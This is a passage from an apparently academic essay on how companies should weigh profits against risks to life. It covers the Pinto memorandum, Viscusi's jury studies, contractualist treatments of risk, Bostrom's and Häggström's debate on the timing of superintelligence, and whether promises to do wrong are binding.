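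Waiting a year lowers the chance to 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit for 50 deaths. But this accident would kill 100,000, and HSE expects analysts to adjust the limit for different numbers of deaths. If the limit tightens in proportion to the deaths, it becomes 1 in 10 million, and the company would still be barred from releasing the product after the delay. HSE designed the limit for chemical works and similar sites, and says that its figures are guidelines. It based the limit on industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk after improvements ministers had judged just tolerable. The limit therefore reflects what one society tolerated near one group of factories. It may be a sensible starting point, but it can hardly show how much risk a company may impose on 300 million people.

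### The Pinto memorandum

The best-known corporate attempt to weigh lives against money is a Ford memorandum from the 1970s. Ford's analysts compared the cost of a safer fuel system, at $11 a vehicle or $137.5 million in all, with benefits of $49.6 million, and found that it was not worth the money. In a lawsuit over a 1972 crash, lawyers used the memorandum to portray Ford as indifferent to human life. Another car had hit a Ford Pinto from behind after it stopped on a freeway, and the fuel caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the court later cut to $3.5 million.

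Ford's memorandum does not support the common belief that the company calculated that paying the Pinto's victims would be cheaper than fixing the car. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains that the memorandum concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and that Ford prepared it in response to a regulation the government was considering. The estimated cost of $137.5 million, at $11 per vehicle, covered 12.5 million vehicles, so the calculation was not about the Pinto alone.

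The analysis does show that Ford was willing to put a price on deaths, and its price of $200,000 per death was low. Viscusi attributes the figure to typical court awards, which mostly replace the victim's lost income, although the government's own estimate of the cost of a road death in 1972 was about the same. Whichever source Ford used, the figure measured what survivors lose rather than what people would pay to stay alive.

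A similar memorandum at General Motors shows how much the result can depend on the value assigned to each death. In 1973, an engineer named Edward Ivey also valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. Lawyers later argued that the company could have moved the fuel tank to a safer place for $8.59. Viscusi recalculates the benefit using $7 million per death and gets $77 per car. On his figures, the benefit exceeded the cost, and General Motors should have moved the tank.

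### Viscusi's mock jurors

Viscusi studied whether juries punish companies for putting the wrong price on lives or for pricing them at all. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service written cases about a carmaker that had declined to change a vehicle's electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per death. The courts had already awarded $800,000 to victims' families. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. *Punitive Damages* reports a follow-up study of 206 people that tested two more versions of the case.

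| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each death at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each death at $3 million, the government's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: an engineer's analysis, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
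| Follow-up: analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had improved other safety features | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi argues that jurors used its figure as a starting point and felt they had to go above it. This fits the results better than the idea that jurors were angry about lives being undervalued, which should have led them to penalize the $800,000 company most. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds the results unsurprising after the uproar over the Pinto.

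But 85% of participants wanted to punish a company that had made no calculation. Most of them apparently objected to the missing safety feature, and putting a price on lives affected the size of the penalty more than the decision to impose one. The participants were also answering a survey, and did not hear arguments from lawyers or discuss the case with other jurors.

None of this shows that weighing safety against returns is wrong, because jurors judge the decision knowing that someone died. In an escalator case, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the injured passenger appears in court as "a person, not a probability", while the people the design protected are invisible. When an $11 part could have prevented a death, leaving it out looks damning even if it would not have been worth fitting to millions of cars.

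Viscusi thinks such verdicts have taught companies not to analyse safety at all. In 2014, regulators fined General Motors $35 million for failing to report a faulty ignition switch linked to 13 deaths. The company's 315-page investigation mentioned no study of the switch's safety. That omission fits Viscusi's theory, but neglect would explain it equally well. He proposes that courts protect companies whose analyses follow government methods and use the government's value for a life. The protection would cover an early release in the ordinary version of the release example, because Viscusi's method uses no disproportion factor.

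### Whether lives and money can be compared

Some people object to weighing safety against returns because they believe no sum of money is worth a life. Ivey shared this worry, writing in his memorandum that a death is "really beyond value, subjectively", but he still used a value of $200,000 per death.

The usual reply is that the value of a statistical life measures what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not what a person is worth. HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million meant that the average person would pay about £10 to reduce that risk by 1 in 100,000. People make such choices whenever they buy a car without every available safety feature. Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer once considered a regulation that would cost $100 billion to save ten lives a year over forty years. He calculated that this was like asking every buyer to pay an extra $48,077 for a slightly safer car.

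Refusing to put a dollar value on lives can also leave them less protected. In 1982, the American workplace safety agency proposed a rule on informing workers about hazards. The agency considered lives too sacred to value, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical bills the rule would prevent, and these benefits did not exceed the costs. The White House budget office rejected the rule. Viscusi then redid the analysis at $3 million per life and found that the benefits exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

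These replies defend using some number, but not any particular one. Willingness to pay rises with income. Viscusi cites studies in India with a median value of about $1.4 million, against $7 million in the United States. At the Indian figure, 90 expected deaths come to $126 million, and the company would have to wait only if the disproportion factor were at least about 32. Few people would say that endangering Indians is a fifth as bad as endangering Americans. Agencies avoid part of this problem by using one average for a whole country. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried valuing the over-65s at 37% less, a public outcry made it stop. A company that sells worldwide could likewise use one figure for everyone, but it would then be using the figure to express equal concern rather than to measure what people would pay.

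The amount people will pay to reduce their own risks also does not determine what others may do to them. Someone who declines to spend $5 on a safer car has not given a stranger permission to endanger her for $5.

### The company as judge in its own cause

Even if lives and money are comparable, a company that stands to gain $4 billion is a poor choice to make the comparison. The disproportion factor helps by leaving room for error. With a factor of 10, the managers in the release example could understate the benefit of waiting by a factor of three and would still have to wait. But errors multiply, so if they halve their estimate of expected deaths and double their estimate of the cost, the ratio rises from 3.1 to 12.5 and they would be allowed to release.

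Having someone else check the result is the better protection. British law puts the burden of proof on the company, and the courts make the final decision. HSE's inspectors can challenge inflated costs, such as the price of a deluxe safety measure when a standard one would do. Viscusi suggests that American carmakers could submit their analyses to the Department of Transportation for approval.

But outside judges have biases too. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that companies often pay for needless precautions because that is easier than arguing with a regulator. During the British safety review of one reactor, its designers added expensive air filters, which cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Inspectors get blamed for accidents but not for overpriced reactors. In the mission version, an inspector with the same incentives would make the patients wait.

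### When gains and risks fall on different people

Hand's formula adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. This is least troubling when the same people do both. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, argues that informed buyers will choose sensible levels of safety for themselves, because they save the money and bear the risk. He adds that this argument does not cover environmental hazards, which people bear without buying anything, and he leaves those to government regulation. His defence of corporate weighing is therefore weakest for the outsiders in the release example.

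HSE gives some weight to the difference. Its limit on risk to the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. It also acts against risks well below its limits when one person profits at another's expense. In the 1990s, the average risk from gas accidents was low enough to be broadly acceptable, but HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were endangering their tenants, many of them young, to avoid the cost of simple safety checks.

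Defenders of weighing can reply that the gains are large enough to share. If the company released now and paid each of the 300 million people $4.26, the average person would be fully compensated for the extra risk. The payments would total about $1.28 billion, and investors would still be $2.7 billion better off than if the company had waited. But companies that release early do not normally pay the people they put at risk, so investors keep the whole $4 billion. The release passes Hand's formula whether or not those people are paid.

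## Justifying a risk to each person exposed to it

Unlike Hand's formula, which allows one person's gain to offset another person's danger, the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon requires people to justify their actions to each person individually. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that, on this theory, an act is right only if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and they may not combine their objections. When every option is bad for somebody, the right option is the one to which the strongest individual objection is weakest.

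This is why the football viewers cannot outweigh Scanlon's trapped technician. Nobody experiences the sum of their disappointments. In the release example, managers may not treat the investors' $4 billion as a single loss. But they may not add up the risks to the people in danger either, and each of those people bears an added risk of only 3 in 10 million. Whether contractualism protects them depends on how it handles risk, and contractualists disagree about that.

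### Frick's vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless health officials produce one of several vaccines:

- The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- The third saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 children whom the officials can already identify.

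Ex ante contractualists, including Frick, compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger considers one child, Ann, and scores a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine gives her an expected score of 8, and the second gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same is true of every other child. If she dies, the officials can tell her parents that they chose what was best for her, given what they knew. They could not say that to the parents of the 1,000 identified children, so Frick ranks the third vaccine last.

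Ex post contractualists consider how people will fare once the outcome is known. If the officials choose the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will probably die, and at least one almost certainly will. A child who dies loses far more than one who loses the use of a leg, so on this view the officials must choose the first vaccine, even though a million children will then walk on crutches. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later abandoned it, crediting Frick.

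### The release example, person by person

In the mission version, suppose that anyone might catch the disease. Each of the 300 million people then has a 1 in 150,000 chance of being one of the 2,000 patients whom an early release would save. The early release also adds about a 1 in 3.3 million chance of dying in an accident. Everyone's prospects are better with an early release, so on the ex ante view the company should release now.

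If the patients already have the disease, almost everyone else bears the risk of releasing the treatment without benefiting from it. This hardly strengthens their case against the release, because a patient who will certainly die without the treatment has a much stronger objection to waiting than any of them has to the release. By this reasoning, the company would have to release the treatment even if it would save only one patient and add 90 expected deaths.

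Frick accepts a milder version of this result. In his example, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money reducing 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones because no other miner has as strong a claim. If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that his theory "goes too far" in this case and must be supplemented by a separate principle about the total loss of life. Rüger replies that a theory contributes little if its defenders must add other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

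When only investors gain, the ex ante view is surprisingly favorable to them. If the $4 billion belongs to 40 million savers, each loses $100 by waiting. At the regulators' value of $14.2 million per expected death, each exposed person's added risk is valued at $4.26. Each saver therefore has a stronger objection than each exposed person, unless a dollar's worth of danger counts for more than 23 times as much as a dollar of lost returns. The number of people exposed doesn't affect this comparison, so the answer would be the same if the product endangered 3 billion people to the same degree and added 900 expected deaths.

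An example from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau shows why many contractualists resist discounting each person's objection by the probability of harm. A hundred labourers are about to till a field with a mine in it, and one of them is certain to set it off. Only one expert can remove the mine, and doing so would give the expert pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the labourer's injury. Ex ante, each labourer's objection shrinks to 1% of the injury, which is less than the harm of pneumonia, so the expert may leave the mine in place.

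The ex post view would send the expert out, but it is harder to apply to the release example. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives a victim's objection its full weight when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer the harm. An early release carries 100 expected deaths, yet there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will die in an accident. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, rejects the ex post view but suggests that in such cases its supporters should discount the objection of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that no harm occurs. Waiting lowers the chance of an accident by 9 in 10,000, so the worst-off person's objection to an early release is worth about $12,800.

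| Who gains from an early release | What waiting costs them | Ex ante view | Ex post view, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, since anyone might become a patient | A 1 in 150,000 risk of death each | Release | Release |
| 2,000 known patients | Their lives | Release | Release |
| 20,000 pensioners | $200,000 each | Release | Release |
| 40 million savers | $100 each | Release | Wait |

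The ex post results would be different if the deaths happened separately. Suppose an early release would kill 90 people one at a time, and waiting would kill nobody. Somebody's death would then be certain, and neither a saver's loss nor a pensioner's could outweigh it. So the ex post view is stricter about a steady series of deaths than about a rare disaster with the same expected toll. British regulators tend to be stricter about disasters, with a special limit for accidents that kill 50 or more. The ex ante view treats both cases alike, because each person's risk is the same.

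### Hidden sums and convenient ignorance

Rüger argues that Frick's view adds up small harms after all. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot through the one box made of ordinary glass and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose stronger glass will stop the bullets but splinter and disfigure the people inside. Rüger scores a disfigured life at 9.5 out of 10.

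If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists must spare her, because nobody else's injury compares with death. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, we should now let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

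With these scores, the answer also depends on the number of hostages. With 19 others, each hostage would have better prospects if the villain spared the person in the ordinary box, but with 21 others, each would have better prospects if he didn't, even though nobody's injury would be any worse. Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating. Rüger thinks it sacrifices one person's life to protect many from a minor harm, which contractualism was supposed to forbid.

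Under the ex ante view, losing information can also make a risk easier to justify. Rüger imagines that tests have identified the 1,000 children whom the third vaccine will not protect, and that a computer failure then destroys the list. Before the failure, the view ranks this vaccine below the one that paralyses a leg. Afterwards, it ranks this vaccine higher because each child now has a 99.9% chance of survival, even though the same 1,000 children would still die.

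A company could exploit this by not finding out whom its product will hurt. If it screened its customers and found 90 whom the product was certain to kill, each of the 90 would have an overwhelming objection to the release, but without screening each customer can object only to a tiny risk. Frick limits this problem by excusing ignorance only when removing it would require more than anyone could reasonably demand, so a company could not use his answer to justify skipping a cheap blood test.

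Scanlon originally worried that the ex ante view might allow doctors to pick a few people at random for painful experiments, since everyone's prospects could improve. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) reports Frick's reply that each step of a policy must be justifiable to everyone at the time someone takes it. The experimenters could not justify the experiment to an unwilling subject already in the laboratory. Similarly, a company must be able to justify continuing to sell a product, even if the odds were good at launch. If customers in one town start to fall ill, it has to justify further sales to them, given what it now knows.

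Some critics think the problem is contractualism itself. Joe Horton argues that minimizing the strongest individual complaint has implausible implications under risk, whether we judge complaints by people's prospects or by outcomes.

### Victims without names

Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante view without discounting a victim's objection just because nobody knows who the victim is. He would give a full objection to anyone whose fate is already settled. His example, borrowed from Michael Otsuka, is a government that can stop a plague in one of two ways. One will cause a Florida man, Bob Johnson, to lose his leg. The other will spread dust over California and kill the one resident, out of 40 million, who has a particular genetic trait. That resident already exists and would certainly die if the dust were spread, so Steuwer would let Johnson lose his leg.

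If a roulette wheel picked the victim truly at random, nobody would be doomed before it spun. Each Californian would face a risk of 1 in 40 million, and Steuwer would permit the government to choose California.

A company that followed Steuwer's view would gain nothing by refusing to screen its customers. But the view is hard to apply when nobody knows whether there will be any victims. If the accident in the release example depends on a design fault, the product either already has the fault or does not. The true chance of an accident might then be close to 0 or close to 1. The figure of 1 in 1,000 would only reflect what the managers know, though they would have little choice but to use it.

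Otsuka and Sune Holm instead defend the ex post view. Frick had objected that this view treats a group of children differently from a child on her own. If Clara were the only patient and the second vaccine were the best choice for her, she would have no complaint about a bad outcome. Frick sees no reason why she should gain one because other children took the same gamble. Defenders answer that when officials treat a million children, they know that somebody will die as a result of their choice, which they do not know when they treat Clara alone. Frick thinks this reintroduces aggregation, since it strengthens one child's complaint by appealing to what would have happened to others.

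Suikkanen combines the two views. He judges principles by how people's lives turn out, but lets people object both to the harm they suffer and to the risks they had to live with. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun does not fire, Smith can still object to the danger. If it does fire, Smith has two objections, and contractualism allows a person to add up his own objections. In the vaccine case, a child who dies after the second vaccine can object to her death and to the small risk of it. A child who gets the first vaccine can object to a paralysed leg and to a near-certain risk of paralysis. If objections to risk are strong enough, the second vaccine is the justified choice.

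It is difficult to decide how strong they are. Suikkanen says that some version of his view will match the right principles, whatever those turn out to be. That defends contractualism against counterexamples, but it gives little guidance to a company that does not yet know which principles are right. The paralysis caused by the first vaccine also seems to count twice, once as a harm and once as a risk.

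### What compensation changes

One way to make a risk more acceptable is to promise to compensate anyone it harms. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths and get no benefit from air travel, and each has a 1 in a million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. Airlines could promise that sum to each victim, or they could pay each of the ten million people 50 cents in advance and owe nothing more.

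Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person ex ante, so the ex ante view gives Jeb no reason to reject the advance payment. If the payment rose to $1, the view would favour it. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already received his dollar.

An ex ante contractualist can answer that everyone has a duty to help Jeb once he is hurt. Endörfer replies that if the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If the duty requires help worth as much as the $500,000, the ex post view can permit air travel too, which undercuts the common objection that it forbids nearly everything. Another answer is that people fear being left without compensation, but Endörfer says that airlines could add a little to the advance payment to cover that fear.

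Compensation does much less to justify a risk when the victims die. Robert Nozick counts compensation as full only if it leaves the person no worse off than if the act had never happened, and no payment can do that for the dead. Money paid to the family makes up only for the family's own losses.

A promise to pay also protects people only if the company can keep it. An early release adds 90 deaths on average, which at $1 million per death would cost the company an average of $90 million, whether people died one at a time or in a single accident. If they died one at a time, a large company could pay their families out of its revenue. But if a single accident left it owing $100 billion, a company with $5 billion in assets and insurance could pay only a twentieth of what it had promised. Yunmeng Cai, whose view Endörfer largely shares, thinks that anyone who imposes a risk must guarantee victims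 enough compensation to reasonably reduce their harm. This company could not give that guarantee, and the people at risk would be right to discount its promise.

### Life expectancy and superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today may have good reason to accept a high risk of human extinction in order to build AI far more capable than humans. He compares this to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He asks how building such AI would affect the life expectancy of people who already exist, and deliberately leaves out future generations.

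In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

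That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models, like the release example, allow a delay in which safety improves while people continue to die. Under many settings, the best policy in these models is to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for a few months or years to test the finished system before deploying it.

A short delay would probably do less harm than the models imply. They use a death rate of 1 person in 40 each year before the launch, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 1 in 130 a year in a world of about eight billion people.

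An average life expectancy also does not show that a launch is in each person's interest. Suppose a launch has a 50% risk of causing extinction and would otherwise add 20 years to everyone's life. It would raise the life expectancy of someone with 10 years left to 15 years, but lower that of someone with 60 years left to 40. On Frick's view, the younger person's loss of 20 years is a stronger objection than the older person's missed gain of five, so the launch would be wrong. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would generally favour an earlier launch.

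Even if a launch improved every living person's prospects, those prospects would not capture the difference between many deaths and human extinction. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people gives each person the same risk of death as a policy that is certain to kill eight million people chosen at random, so a test based only on each person's risk treats the two alike. Humanity would survive the second policy, but the discounted ex post view prefers the gamble with extinction because the second policy is certain to kill somebody.

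Contractualists can narrow the gap by counting other personal losses. A parent has a stronger objection to dying along with her children than to dying alone. But the loss of everything people might have gone on to do does not reduce any one person's life expectancy, and an objection based on the overall value of that lost future is not a personal one. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to each other, so a contractualist could still condemn the gamble on other grounds.

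In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and measures people's well-being while mostly ignoring what they want. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he does not endorse this way of judging, and that he was examining one part of a more complex ethics. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It therefore gives a company little justification for launching early.

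### Consent, and people who cannot give it

A surgeon normally needs a patient's consent to operate, even if the operation would improve the patient's chances. Häggström points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first, whereas AI companies have not asked the people they might endanger. But a company cannot simply require consent from everyone at risk. If each of 300 million people had a veto, one refusal would stop the product, and hardly any large project could go ahead. Sven Ove Hansson has argued that a procedure without individual vetoes should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out.

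Häggström proposes collective consent instead. He thinks AI companies should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he calls for elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. This would be much better than letting a few executives decide, but a majority can still vote to endanger a minority. In the example with a 50% risk, voters with 10 years left to live could outvote those with 60.

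Under contractualism, one person's objection can rule out a project that a majority supports if the objection is strong enough, but a mere refusal cannot. The theory relies on the reasons that people in a given position would normally have, not on their actual agreement, so it can cover bystanders whom a company could never contact. For the same reason, it cannot replace consent where asking is possible. A company can ask its customers and test users, but their agreement does not cover its neighbours.

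People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would tolerate up to a 2% chance that AI development causes human extinction, and he calls a person's limit their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, and agreeing to the first does not mean agreeing to the other 34.

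Future people cannot consent to a risk, but some of them can still have objections to it. If a company buries toxic waste that will leak in 2080, the people who live nearby then will have the same reasons to object as anyone living there now, even though nobody yet knows who they will be.

People who will never be born because humanity has died out are a harder case, since they can never object. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the very distant future, appeal to the enormous number of lives that could be at stake, but a contractualist cannot add those lives together. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermism conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up different people's claims, on both the ex ante and the ex post view.

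Häggström has some sympathy with longtermism, but he has come to think arguments about AI don't need it. If an AI might kill everyone by 2030, people alive today have a strong objection on their own behalf.

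## Whether promises and contracts to act wrongly bind

The rules compared so far all assume that a company that has promised its investors to release a product this year owes them something. Some philosophers think that a promise to do wrong is not binding. If they are right, and releasing the product now would be wrong, the investors cannot appeal to the promise, and the company has no conflict of duties to settle.

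### Void or outweighed

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, reported the common opinion that a promise to do something immoral does not bind, because the duty not to do it came first. Otherwise people could escape any duty by promising not to perform it, which he thought absurd.

One explanation is that people who make promises give up some of their own freedom. Someone who promises to have lunch with a friend was free to eat elsewhere and no longer is. But nobody is free to rob a bank, so a promise to rob one gives up no freedom. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, finds an early version of this idea in the jurist Hugo Grotius, who wrote in 1625 that a promise gets its force from the promisor's power and extends no further than that power.

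Seana Shiffrin argues that a robber who promises an accomplice to rob a bank has no more reason to rob it than she had before. Gary Watson adds that if such promises created reasons, people could make their own actions less bad by promising to do them. He thinks small wrongs show the problem best, as Liberman (2015) explains in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*. Suppose someone promises to steal $2 from an officemate's wallet to buy a friend a coffee. If such a promise has any weight, it must be enough to justify some very trivial theft. J. E. J. Altham suggested that wicked promises are invalid, by analogy with wicked commands.

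On the opposing view, the promise binds, but the duty not to do wrong usually outweighs it. Margaret Gilbert holds that promises bind whatever their content, and treats whether people ought to keep them as a separate question. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw no contradiction in saying that a person has an obligation to do something and ought not to do it.

The two views can lead a board to different decisions. Suppose the board follows a gross disproportion test with a factor of 4, which allows release now only if delay costs more than about $5.1 billion. The investors' $4 billion is not enough, but if breaking the company's word counts as a further $1.2 billion, the total is $5.2 billion and the board may release. On the void view, the promise cannot make up the difference, because the release would be wrong without it. The board still needs a priority rule to determine whether the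 release would be wrong without the promise, so the void view does not replace such a rule.

### Owens's argument

Owens's case for the outweighed view starts from three marks of an obligation. It makes sense for a person to do something simply because she thinks she is obliged to. She also excludes some competing considerations from her thinking; for example, someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend ignores a more attractive invitation. If she fails to meet the obligation, guilt is normally appropriate.

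He then considers a man who has promised to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery. The man might sensibly turn up just because he gave his word, and he might disregard the danger to himself. If he stays away, he may well feel guilty about letting his accomplices down.

A critic could say that a driver who loses his nerve should be ashamed of his cowardice but has not wronged the other robbers. Owens replies by supposing that the robbers notice the driver's nerves and release him from his promise before the robbery. The driver has already shown himself to be a coward, yet he should be relieved, because he has avoided doing something worse. Owens thinks this further wrong can only be breaking the promise. He gives the same answer to Shiffrin, who says that the driver's wrong was pretending that he could bind himself. The release comes too late to undo any pretence, but it still improves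 the driver's position.

The driver's behaviour makes sense, but this proves little, since a man who wrongly believed he was bound would behave in the same way. The argument depends mainly on guilt, and a hired killer is a harder case for it. He too might go through with the job because he gave his word. But if he repents and spares the victim, it is hard to believe he should feel guilty towards his client or ask for forgiveness. The getaway driver seems different partly because his accomplices are relying on him and may be caught in a gunfight. Owens insists that the guilt does not depend on such consequences, but without them the driver looks much more like the killer.

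Owens concludes that wrongness alone does not cancel an obligation, though he allows that some promises may not bind because the acts promised are so abhorrent that there is no value in being able to bind anyone to them. He supports the conclusion by comparing promises with military orders. A soldier told to commandeer a private car may doubt that it is right and still be obliged to obey, because an army could not function if every morally doubtful order were void. But a soldier told to kill large numbers of civilians has to judge for himself whether the killing is justified.

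Business is closer to the first order than the second. Companies constantly do things that somebody could reasonably call wrong, such as closing a town's only factory. A contract that lapsed whenever a manager had a reasonable moral doubt would be worth very little.

### Smith's paradox

If promises to do wrong carry moral weight, people can abuse them. Holly Smith (1997), in *A Paradox of Promising*, imagines a dean who has money for one temporary teacher. Other departments need the post much more than Classics does, so giving it to Classics would be wrong. But Classics would hire the dean's cousin, so the dean promises the department the money and then says she has to keep her word.

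In *Promising to Do Wrong*, Lin assigns points to the reasons for each choice in an example where History is the department in greatest need. On the ordinary view, keeping a promise adds 5 points and breaking one subtracts 5.

| | Money to Classics | Money to History |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 8 | 10 |
| Promise to Classics, ordinary view | 8 + 5 = 13 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Promise to Classics, Smith's view | 8 + 0 = 8 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

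On the ordinary view, the dean does best by making the promise and keeping it. Smith points out, however, that a promise to commit murder can never make the murder right, because the evil of the act always outweighs the promise. It may also be wrong to make some promises. Still, she rejects a general ban on promising to do what would otherwise be wrong. For example, another dean promises three posts to Chemistry to attract an outstanding head of department, although English and History need the posts more. He was right to make the promise because the university gains so much from the hire.

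Her solution is that keeping a promise has no moral value in itself, although breaking one counts against an option. The first dean's best option is then to make no promise and give the money to History, which scores 10.

Lin objects that breaking a promise does not always seem to make things worse. If someone promises to shop on Saturday but goes on Sunday by innocent mistake, and the delay hardly affects anybody, it is hard to see what has been lost. That is a fair point about mistakes, but a company that delays a release breaks its promise knowingly.

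Smith's solution has a bigger drawback for the public. Suppose executives promise investors an early release date because their bonuses depend on it. If the reasons for releasing early start at 8 and the reasons for waiting start at 10, then on her view the executives should not make the promise. Once they have made it, though, the score for waiting drops to 5, so they should release early. They should wait only if the promise weighs less. For example, if breaking it lowers the score for waiting by half a point, waiting is still better, by 9.5 to 8.

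### Turning a reason into a duty

More recently, Riedener and Schwind have argued in *The Point of Promises* that a promise cannot create a duty out of nothing. On their account, every valid promise has a point, which is a reason, independent of the promise, to do something for the other person's sake. The promise strengthens that reason and protects it against some competing ones. If a violinist promises her neighbour not to play on Sundays and he gradually goes deaf, her duty fades as her playing disturbs him less.

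They apply this to Uma, who promises Theo that she will kill Vincent, his rival for a job. Killing Vincent would help Theo, but the duty not to kill forbids Uma to treat this as a reason for killing. That leaves no reason for killing that the promise could strengthen, so she has no obligation to do it. But the promise was meant to help Theo find work, which is still a good reason for other acts. If both of them sincerely thought the killing was permissible and then realise their mistake, Theo can ask her to proofread his application instead.

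This result is less convincing in the case of a professional killer. If a client wants his uncle dead so that he can inherit a fortune, the killer would seem to owe the client honest help with getting rich. Riedener and Schwind could reply that the point of a promise is whatever reason the parties communicated, and that here it was only the uncle's death. When the point of a promise is immoral, they hold that the promise creates no duty at all.

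Their example of a promise with an immoral point involves a couple who expect a friend to ask to borrow their car on Friday. They owe him the loan because they have borrowed his car for years. To get out of it, one promises the other to take the car to a mechanic on Wednesday. Since the promise's only point is to escape a duty, it binds nobody. A board would be doing much the same if it asked a friendly investor to demand a huge penalty for delay just so it could say more safety work was unaffordable.

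Most investors legitimately want a return on their money. If an early release would be wrong, their interest in a return cannot justify it, but it still gives the company a reason to serve investors in other ways. The company might have to license a safe part of its technology, or hire more engineers to shorten the delay.

### What the company still owes

According to Liberman, a company that justifiably breaks a binding promise has to make some amends, but a company that fails to keep an invalid one owes nothing for the breach. If the reason for breaking a binding promise is good, an explanation may be enough. The company owes more if the other person has relied on the promise or has already done her part of a bargain, as investors have once they've paid in their money.

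Amends of this kind do not imply blame. Owens imagines someone who has promised a scarce life-saving drug to one group of patients and then finds that it would save more people in another group. If she is right to give it to the larger group, the first group should not blame her. But she has still wronged them and could reasonably ask for their forgiveness, which she would have no reason to do if she had never promised them the drug.

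Even on the void view, the company still has obligations to its investors. Watson accepts that people can complain about a careless promise, or about not being warned in time that it would not be kept. If the company only raised investors' expectations, it can put things right by warning them early enough, but if it made a binding promise, a warning is second best to keeping it.

The views also differ on what happens if the danger disappears. In Liberman's example, an employer promises Gia a job, although better candidates have applied and it would be wrong to pass them over. The better candidates then all withdraw. Liberman thinks the employer must now hire Gia, even though equally good candidates remain. This is easy to explain if the promise was binding all along but something else outweighed it. On that view, if new tests show in March that the product is safe, investors can insist on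 a release that year. If the promise had been void from the start, they would need a new one.

### Wrongful terms and ordinary promises

Few investors ask a company to endanger anyone, but a company may promise them a release date and later find that it can meet the date only by putting people at risk. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose test Watson endorses, treats such promises differently from promises to do something wicked. She holds that a promise to join a terrorist plot is void because the person who accepts it is at fault. But if someone promises to lend a friend a book and then discovers that it belongs to somebody else, she holds that the promise still binds, even though keeping it would mean stealing the book, because the friend did nothing wrong by accepting.

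The promise in the release example is valid on Thomson's test. The managers promised a release date before they learned of the danger, and investors who knew nothing of the danger were not at fault for accepting the promise. So philosophers who consider wicked promises void can agree with Owens that these investors have a real claim, which the danger to the public may outweigh.

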